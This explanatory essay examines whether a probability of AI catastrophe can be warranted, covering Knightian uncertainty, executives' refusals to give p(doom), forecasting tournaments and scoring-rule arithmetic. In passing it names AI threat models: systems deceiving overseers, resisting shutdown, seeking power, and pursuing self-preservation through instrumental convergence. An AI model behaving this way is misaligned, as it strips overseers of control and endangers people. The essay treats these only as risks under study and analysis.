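# Declining to state a probability of AI catastrophe on grounds of Knightian and radical uncertainty

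## What does it mean to say that AI catastrophe has no probability?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. AI researchers shared such figures among themselves for years before the general public took notice. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) dates the public attention to September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

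Many people will state a probability of AI catastrophe when asked. Others decline, some of them on principle, because they think nothing warrants a number for such an event and that stating one is misleading. Their reasons come from economics and decision theory, where writers since 1921 have distinguished risk, which has known probabilities, from uncertainty, which has none. Their main opponents are Bayesians, who hold that rational beliefs are credences (degrees of belief expressed as numbers between 0 and 1) and that people should update them on evidence by the rules of probability. Bayesians usually reply that a person who refuses to state a number still acts on one.

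Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has declined in several interviews to give a probability. He explained why most fully in 2025, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked for his p(doom). In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he says he has no number because one "would imply a level of precision that is not there". He calls the notion a little ridiculous and says he does not know how other people arrive at their figures. He also calls the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible, which he finds sobering enough. He says nobody knows what the systems will be able to do, how fast they will take off or how controllable they will be.

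The blunter word "nonsense" comes from second-hand records. Hassabis appeared on the technology podcast Hard Fork in February 2024 (The New York Times, *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis*, 2024). A listener's record, *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, reports that he told the hosts it is nonsense to put a probability on AI catastrophe, though he is sure the risk is above zero and deserves careful research. Teamday's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, an unofficial summary of a December 2025 interview, also uses the word. Axios' own article on the interview, *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), doesn't mention p(doom), but it shows that he takes smaller catastrophes seriously, since he thinks AI-assisted attacks on energy and water systems are probably almost happening already.

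On Hard Fork, Hassabis argued that nobody knows how dangerous AI is, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the scientists who built the field, take opposite views of the danger. The listener who took the notes found this hard to accept from someone so well placed to judge which of the two has the better arguments. The complaint seems fair, since two experts can disagree because one of them is wrong, and a third may be able to tell which. Still, when both sides have had the same facts for years and remain far apart, the facts probably do not settle the matter. Hassabis's refusal to give a probability is provisional, because he was describing the evidence in 2024 and hoped to have a better answer in five years. He later told Fridman that work on defining the risks probably needs ten times its present effort.

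### Two meanings of probability

People arguing over p(doom) shift between two senses of "probability". In one sense, a probability is a frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. A life insurer estimates the chance that a 60-year-old will die this year by counting deaths among many 60-year-olds. Statisticians call such a set of past cases the reference class, and human extinction by AI has no obvious one. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) points out that nobody has observed such an event and that no field has a track record of predicting one.

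In the other sense, a probability is a credence. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.3 regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. People can hold a credence about a single event without any past cases, though a good credence usually depends on them. A forecaster's credences can also be tested together. If she is well calibrated, about three in ten of the events she rates at 0.3 will happen. The ticket doesn't work for extinction, because no one would be left to collect on it, and most of the calibration test doesn't work either. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, wanted forecasters to tie a prediction to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is unsatisfactory when the prediction is that everyone will die.

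The p(doom) figures that people quote in public are credences, but some critics fault them for not being measurements. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected that Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% rests on neither science nor research. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports Hinton's reply that he was not predicting anything and wanted people to grasp that something extremely serious could really happen. He added that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of overturning. Huang is right that the figure isn't based on a measurement, but Hinton never claimed it was. They still disagree about whether a credence with so little support deserves attention.

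A more mundane difficulty is that the published figures concern different events. Hubinger's is for all humans dying within ten years. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, gives Hinton's as 10% to 20% for extinction within three decades. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction and has no date. Fridman asked Hassabis about human civilization destroying itself, without mentioning AI.

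Anyone could decline to answer a question this vague, but it can be made precise. Tetlock now takes part in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast the chance that AI will kill a given number of people, from a thousand up to a tenth of the world's population. Harford reports that the forecast chance of AI killing roughly a billion people is below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These forecasts specify both the event and the date, but a person who declines on grounds of uncertainty would still decline to give one, because even a precise question can lack an answer that anyone has reason to believe.

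### A die, an urn and an invention

The American economist Frank Knight gave the position its vocabulary in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), which tried to explain why profit exists. A business that can measure a hazard can insure against it or treat it as an ordinary cost. In one of Knight's examples, a champagne maker loses nearly the same proportion of bottles to bursting every year, and so can count the loss as a cost of production. Competition removes any gain from bearing such a hazard, so Knight concluded that profit is the reward for judgment in situations that nobody can measure. Knight called the measurable hazards "risk" and the rest "uncertainty", and argued that uncertainty can't be measured because the situation is too unusual for anyone to assemble a group of similar instances. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when people can name the possible outcomes but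 cannot assign probabilities to them.

John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction in a 1937 article defending his *General Theory* against its critics. His examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability on such matters: "We simply do not know." He did not count roulette as uncertain in this sense, and he considered even the weather only moderately so. He added that practical people still have to act under uncertainty, and that they behave as if they had calculated the probabilities.

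John Kay, an economist, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, extended the idea in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that large decisions often involve radical uncertainty, in which nobody can name or describe all the relevant outcomes.

A die is the standard example of risk. It is symmetrical and has six faces, so the probability of rolling a six is 1/6, and a few thousand throws would confirm it. Everyone who knows the facts arrives at the same number.

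An urn containing 100 balls, each red or black in an undisclosed mixture, illustrates Knightian uncertainty. The possible outcomes of a draw are clear, but the chance of drawing red is k/100, where k is the number of red balls and could be anything from 0 to 100. Many people would say that their credence in red is one half, and they could reach that figure in at least two ways. They could treat all 101 possible mixtures as equally likely, which makes the average chance of red 1/2, or suppose that whoever filled the urn tossed a fair coin to choose each ball's color, which also gives 1/2.

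The two suppositions agree only until some evidence comes in. Suppose someone draws ten balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and all ten are red. Under the first supposition, the credence that the next ball will be red rises to about 0.92. Under the second it rises only to about 0.55, because a hundred coin tosses almost always produce a mixture close to even, and ten red draws do little to change that. Nothing anyone knows about the urn favors either supposition. So a person who says "one half" can bet with that number, but the number and every later revision of it depend on an assumption that the evidence does not support. Someone who says "one half" about a fair coin gives the same number with much better support.

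An invention that nobody has yet conceived is an example of radical uncertainty. A merchant in 1750 who wanted odds on everything that might close the business for a week could have listed fire, flood, war and theft, but could not have assigned any probability to a computer virus, because describing one takes ideas that nobody had then. Harford retells a milder case from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers had forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, without thinking hard about what sort of machine would supply it. Their forecast might have been exactly right and still not have helped the firm, because its customers could turn to laptops and game consoles. The case is milder because the planners could have imagined the laptop if they had tried.

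It is not obvious whether AI catastrophe is a case of Knightian or radical uncertainty. We can name extinction and several routes to it. Axios lists biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than people can follow. If those were all the routes, the uncertainty would be Knightian. Hassabis's doubts about what the systems will be able to do suggest that the list is incomplete, since an ability nobody has thought of may open a route nobody has described. However, "humanity dies out by 2100" and "humanity does not die out by 2100" cover every possibility, even if the list of routes is incomplete. Radical uncertainty therefore mainly undermines the methods someone might use to work out a probability, and it is less clear that it prevents anyone from having a credence in the event itself.

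### Three claims inside one refusal

"I can't give you a number" can mean at least three things, and people who say it seldom specify which.

1. No credence: the speaker has no degree of belief definite enough to write down, and is not irrational for lacking one.
2. No warrant: the speaker may have a number in mind, as the person at the urn does, but no evidence, model or symmetry supports it over a wide range of others.
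3. No use: the speaker may hold a credence, even a fairly good one, but ought to keep it out of public statements or out of policy.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. The bettor at the urn has a credence but no warrant for it. A doctor may have a well-founded idea of a patient's chances but judge that the patient is better off not hearing the figure. More unusually, Hinton grants most of the no-warrant claim and still gives a number. In a BBC interview that Harford quotes, he called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he also said in the interview that it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%. If he is right, evidence can rule out some numbers without singling one out, and warrant is a matter of degree.

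The three claims are also open to different objections. If a Bayesian showed that every choice a person makes reveals some credence, that would refute the no-credence claim but not the no-warrant claim. The bettor at the urn also reveals a number, but revealing it gives it no further support. A good record of forecasts about comparable events would count against the no-warrant claim. The no-use claim depends on how audiences and governments respond to a figure, and someone could accept it while still thinking it reasonable to hold a p(doom) in private.

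Hassabis touched on all three claims in his short reply to Fridman. Taken literally, his statement that he has no number is the no-credence claim. When he says a number would "imply" precision, he is talking about what listeners would infer, and when he says the precision "is not there", he is talking about warrant. His argument depends mainly on warrant, since the reason he gives each time is that nobody knows, so the no-warrant claim is the fairest one to attribute to him. The listener who took notes on Hard Fork judged his answer a poor way to handle probabilities in one's own head but plausibly a smart way to handle public relations. Someone who thinks that accepts only a version of the no-use claim.

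Other refusers in the academic and policy literature divide along the same lines:

- Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, makes the no-warrant claim on behalf of regulators, who can sometimes name the bad outcomes while having no basis for attaching probabilities to them.
- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, make the no-use claim about policy and rest it on the no-warrant claim.
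- Andrew Lohn, a researcher on AI and security, makes the no-warrant claim about single numbers only, and would have experts report a pair of figures in place of one.

Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* probably makes the no-warrant claim too, although it is easy to read a stronger one into it. In the book, business people estimate how likely their own judgments are to be correct and act on those estimates. Knight denied only that such estimates have the standing of a measured probability.

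### Refusals from people who fear AI and people who do not

The people who declined to give a probability in 2025 and 2026 have very different levels of worry about AI catastrophe. A refusal therefore doesn't by itself show that someone is playing the danger down or hiding a frighteningly high estimate.

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war. In August 2026 she told Royle that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk, but she would say only that "it's not zero" and that anything beyond that was guessing. She applies the same standard to optimistic forecasts. Elon Musk has predicted that money will not matter by 2036, but Ibrahim thinks nobody can really predict what a future state looks like. This consistency counts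 in her favor, because someone who cited uncertainty only against frightening forecasts would be using it as a debating tactic.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed the same statement in 2023 and thinks catastrophe unlikely. When a TMZ reporter asked him for a percentage on Capitol Hill in July 2026, he called the odds "very low" but would not give a figure or even a range, saying that anyone who could must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future (*OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). Six weeks later he sounded more alarmed. Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026) reports him saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development. The two statements are hard to reconcile. If any chance above zero counts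 as a gamble, OpenAI is already taking one. Otherwise, Altman needs some idea of how low is low enough, which is hard to have without at least a rough number.

Huang rejects both the number and the fear. Some of the critics who wrote after Hubinger's post tend to agree. Gold endorses the engineer Bryan Cantrill's view that technologists who spread such fear are acting irresponsibly. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, thinks the 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim she considers wild. Harford questions whether swapping p(doom) estimates is a good way to open a conversation about AI, but he thinks preventing AI from killing everyone is worth discussing.

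These people differ in how much they reveal about the probability. "Not zero" excludes only one value, so it is as true of one in a trillion as of 99%. Hassabis's "non-negligible" goes further, because it means the chance is large enough to matter to what people do. Altman's "very low" implies an upper limit, since nobody who believed the chance was 20% could honestly say it. A Bayesian can reasonably object that each of these phrases is already a rough probability judgment. The people who use them can reply that a rough judgment is all the evidence supports, and that turning it into a percentage would add no knowledge.

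How worried a person should be depends on the stakes and on what anyone can do about the risk, as well as on the odds, so declining to state a probability does not settle how worried to be. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) illustrates this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, though he does not set out to decline a probability. He joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and because with stakes so high he wanted as many people as possible thinking about the risk. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is one thousandth of the world's population. This calculation uses only the change in the probability, not its level, so a person who has no idea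 whether the risk is 2% or 30% can still do it. However, someone without grounds for the level is unlikely to have much better grounds for the 0.1% change.

Declining to state a probability does not settle what to do. Hassabis told Fridman that cautious optimism is the only rational way to proceed, given so much uncertainty and such large stakes on both sides. Someone else could start from the same premises and conclude that the laboratories should stop until they know more. The two would disagree about which mistake is worse, and not knowing the odds does not help resolve that disagreement.

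Hassabis, Ibrahim and Altman all work for companies that build AI, and executives have commercial reasons to avoid stating a number. Altman spoke to Fortune with an OpenAI share offering ahead, and the listener who took notes on Hard Fork suspected that Hassabis was not being fully genuine. Outsiders can't tell whether such refusals come from principle or prudence. They are therefore weak evidence that no probability can be given, and the case for declining has to rest on what people know about AI.

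## Could any evidence warrant a number for AI catastrophe?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case that nobody has adequate grounds for a p(doom). They consider a case in which a forecaster tells a government that AI has, say, a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a few decades, and the government considers restrictions such as forbidding companies to release AI models that anyone can download. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, so the forecaster has to be able to justify the 10% to a skeptic. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to do that: counting past cases, calculating from a theory, and relying on the forecaster's judgment. They argue that none of them works for AI extinction.

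Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving a probability of AI catastrophe. They are happy for academics to forecast extinction, accept that private companies may find the forecasts useful, and largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander's defense of giving probabilities to unique events. Narayanan also worked with Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) on *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a monthly survey in which 339 experts forecast such things as the share of American electricity that AI will use by 2030. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the existing estimates of catastrophe have too little support for governments to act on, though they allow that this could change. The bar for policy is high, so an estimate could be good enough for a private bet and still be too weak to justify a law.

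### Counting past cases

An insurer estimating a driver's chance of an accident has to choose a reference class, such as drivers in the same city, drivers of the same age, or both. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimates might differ by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more for unusual events. Tetlock's example is the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could look up how often negotiations fail, how often states withdraw from international agreements, or how often governments force a change of currency. These frequencies differ, and the facts about Greece don't determine which one to use. This reference class problem affects every estimate based on past cases, including the insurer's, so AI extinction differs from car accidents only in how severe the problem is.

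People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides any evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems too strong. If past technological revolutions had usually ended in mass death, we would have more reason to fear the next one. But nobody can say how much more, and we would need to know that to give a percentage.

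A long record of past cases may not be enough to warrant a number either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal describes a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The researchers who compiled it found that the death tolls followed a power law, a pattern in which larger attacks become rarer at a regular rate. titotal extended the trend line to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years, but advises against taking this figure seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers seven more. A very slight downward curve in the line would make the answer a thousand times smaller, and the slope had changed a great deal even within the 50 years.

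### Calculating from a theory

Asteroid impacts are the one extinction risk for which Narayanan and Kapoor accept a calculated probability. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests, with a few assumptions about physics, indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Like the extrapolation about terrorism, the one about asteroids goes far beyond the data, but it deserves more trust because asteroids follow the same physical laws whatever their size, while terrorists change their methods and governments respond to them.

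However, the calculation covers only the asteroid itself. titotal points out that nobody can reliably estimate the chance that humanity would deflect an asteroid it saw coming. Asteroid risk is still well defined if we leave out human action. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that we can't leave it out for AI, which exists only because people build it. The commenter also doubted that anyone could define a baseline without safety work, since companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

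Engineers calculate failure probabilities for systems that people build and run. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, for example, estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. The method, fault tree analysis, starts from the accident and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers give each of these a probability and combine them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the method is hard to apply to frontier AI because it requires people to list the ways a system can fail in advance, and they can't do this for systems that have general abilities and operate in open-ended settings. Some researchers have adapted the method to AI by tracing paths from a system's abilities to harm in society, and they report bands of risk instead of single probabilities.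 Jackson and colleagues were writing mainly about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, where forecasters have more evidence than they do for extinction.

People have also estimated the risk of losing control of AI step by step. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes one such estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the period up to 2070. He gave a 65% chance that it would become possible and affordable to build AI systems capable of the relevant kind of planning, 80% that there would be strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still looked attractive, and 65% that some of the unsafe ones would seek power in ways that did more than a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the four gives about 14%, and he put the chance of existential catastrophe at 5%.

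The multiplication is valid, but the percentages are judgments, and halving all four would reduce the 14% to less than 1%. Such estimates also go wrong when the forecaster treats dependent steps as independent. titotal recalls that in 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. A candidate strong enough to survive the early stages would have better than a 50% chance of surviving the later ones. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by estimating how likely each step is given the ones before it, but no theory supplies those probabilities for AI, so someone still has to judge them.

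### Asking skilled forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor regard subjective probabilities as guesses that let forecasters avoid explaining them. Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who had a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked in teams through four stages, writing out their reasons and revising their forecasts, and the organizers gave prizes for good explanations. The organizers could not wait to check forecasts about distant dates against outcomes, so for those questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say.

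The extinction question asked for the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, three quarters were at or below 1%, and the lowest quarter were too close to zero to tell apart from it on the graph. So an expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile differed by a factor of at least 100. Leaving out seven people, the 5th percentile of all the forecasts was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

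Months of discussion did little to reduce the spread of forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants and with financial incentives to persuade others. The format may partly explain this. In the comments on the announcement, one participant recalls waiting more than a week for replies and finding most people's notes hasty, and another commenter puts the experts' dropout rate at 51%. Selection may also have widened the gap between experts and superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

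Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found few quantitative models in them. One team worried that AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Others hoped AI would look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

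titotal quotes a companion survey of the public that gives a further reason for doubt. College graduates who answered in percentages put the chance of extinction by AI at 2%. The institute then gave people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. People whose answers depend this much on the form of the question are not basing them on knowledge of the risk. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to handling odds. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still reduce 3% to 0.005%.

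### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked together to find out why people disagreed so much. It recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about one. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

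At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. The definition included a permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

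Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their long-run estimates the most. One of the best was whether outside evaluators would report that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as avoiding shutdown while operating in the wild. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

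The Forecasting Research Institute traced much of the disagreement to broader views of the world. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The two groups reasoned from different past cases, and the choice of cases came before most of the evidence about AI. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the reference class problem is the central difficulty.

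Not every disagreement about AI risk goes this deep. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he contacted, and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with the arguments. Nearly two thirds of the sample had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Some public quarrels over p(doom) might therefore shrink if the participants read more. The adversarial collaboration is better evidence of a lack of grounds, since its participants had done the reading. Much of their dispute about 2100 is about timing, though, since the skeptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years.

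### What a track record can show

If argument can't settle which forecaster is right, past accuracy might. Narayanan and Kapoor write that anyone who gives weight to the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who designed the tournament, conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and nearer events that can stand in for the distant ones are hard to find.

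So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about the abilities of AI systems. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
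|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on such tests. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

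The superforecasters' own answers support raising their 0.38% estimate slightly toward the experts' 3%. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, 78 of them estimated the risk again on the assumption that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labor by 2070. Their median rose from 0.225% to 1%. Someone who now thinks such systems are likely should move the superforecasters' estimate toward 1%, but these answers don't support raising it to 3%.

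Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Both groups expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Participants who had been right about the near future held the full range of views about extinction.

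Later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute show forecasters responding to evidence, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that people mostly keep the views they arrived with. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated the chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. We will know the pace of progress by 2030, so part of the uncertainty is ordinary and will resolve with time. But no event in 2030 will test the judgment that rapid progress implies a 10% chance of catastrophe.

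These figures also depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The same experts put the chance of one by 2030 at 1% or less. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, the panel saw at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years in 18 of 24 risk areas, but "catastrophic" almost certainly covers much smaller disasters in that survey.

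### The forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that even a very long track record could not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers, because the error barely changes the forecaster's score under the usual scoring methods.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If it rains after a forecast of 70%, the score is ln 0.7, or −0.36. After a forecast of 1% it is −4.6, and after a forecast of zero it is minus infinity, which no later success can offset. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Rain after a forecast of 70% scores 0.09, and rain after a forecast of 1% scores 0.98. Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting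 their actual credence.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters, F and G, on events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million event gets 1%. F is the better forecaster, but they say that a 95% chance of F coming out ahead would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration.

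These enormous numbers come from assuming that F and G answer two different sets of questions. Their scores then differ mostly by luck, like the marks of two students who sat different exams. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage with the logarithmic score is on the order of ε² per question, or one part in 10,000, while the variance of each forecaster's scores is about 0.1. Detecting such a small difference in that much noise takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, the advantage is on the order of ε³, and the number of questions rises to 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

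Forecasters in a tournament usually answer the same questions, and then most of the luck cancels. Whenever the true probability is 1% or more, F and G give the same forecast and get exactly the same score. Only the rarer events separate them. Suppose an event has a true probability p below ε. If it doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score is better than G's by about ε − p. If it does happen, F's score is worse by ln(ε/p). Weighting these by their probabilities gives F an average advantage of about

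ε − p − p ln(ε/p).

This averages ε²/4 over all the questions, including the 99% on which the two forecasters tie. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4, far below 0.1.

F's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of questions N, while the standard deviation of the lead grows only with the square root of N. For F to be ahead with 95% probability, the expected lead has to be about 1.645 standard deviations. So

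N = 1.645² × variance / mean² = 2.706 × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000.

For the Brier score, the mean difference is ε³/3 and the variance is ε⁴/3. These give 2.706 × 3/ε², or about 81,000, down from a trillion.

Most of those questions are still wasted on events about which F and G agree. If an organizer asks only about events rarer than 1%, the mean and variance both grow 100-fold, and N falls by a factor of 100, to about 1,080 with the logarithmic score and 810 with the Brier score. These figures are approximate, perhaps to within a factor of two, because only four or five of the events would happen in a sample that size, and the normal distribution behind the 1.645 fits such small counts badly.

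Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor describe one forecaster who puts AI extinction at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. Suppose each gave the same probability for 300 other rare, independent events, and none of them happened. If the chance of each had really been 1%, the probability that none would happen was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So people can detect a habit of overstating rare dangers with a few hundred suitable questions. Weather forecasters have far more than that, and in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) developed tests for forecasts of extreme outcomes and applied them to rainfall in Europe.

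Nobody has a few hundred suitable questions for testing forecasters of AI extinction. The events would have to be rare, independent, already decided, and similar enough to AI extinction for forecasting skill to carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the last condition with a forecaster who is excellent at elections and announces that aliens will land within a year. Their record on elections is no reason to believe the claim about aliens. This part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds even after the arithmetic is corrected. It is the reference class problem again, since whoever judges the forecaster has to decide which past events are similar enough to count. Real forecasters also disagree about common events, which brings back some of the noise, so an organizer would have to score the rare events separately.

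Narayanan and Kapoor make a related claim that scoring rules push estimates upward. A forecaster might find three values equally believable: one in a million, one in ten thousand, and 3%. The median is 0.01%, but the forecaster gets the best expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting the mean, which is about 1%. A Bayesian would see no bias in this, because the mean is the forecaster's credence and one believable chance of 3% is a good reason to worry. Still, the example shows that an estimate of 1% can depend almost entirely on one value that the forecaster cannot rule out.

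### Hickman's reply and the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament's data before moving to the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor soon after their essay appeared. She agrees that many serious risks lack a clear reference class but thinks people should estimate them anyway. For example, nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet analysts can usefully ask how much a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would raise the odds of another use. Ezra Karger, who helped design the tournament, gives a similar defense in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that policy debates already assume the risk is big enough to matter, and that he wanted people to state their starting points openly, even though the experts and the superforecasters might both be wrong.

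Narayanan and Kapoor complained that repeating the tournament might produce different numbers. Hickman counts this in favor of forecasting, since estimates should change when the evidence does. In December 2021, the Metaculus community put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Its estimate was 45% in late January and jumped to 70% on February 11, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on February 24. The example shows that a crowd can turn scattered news into a useful probability. But the forecasters could watch Russian troops gathering, knew how earlier invasions had begun, and got the answer within weeks. An estimate of AI extinction can change just as readily without anyone learning whether it changed by the right amount.

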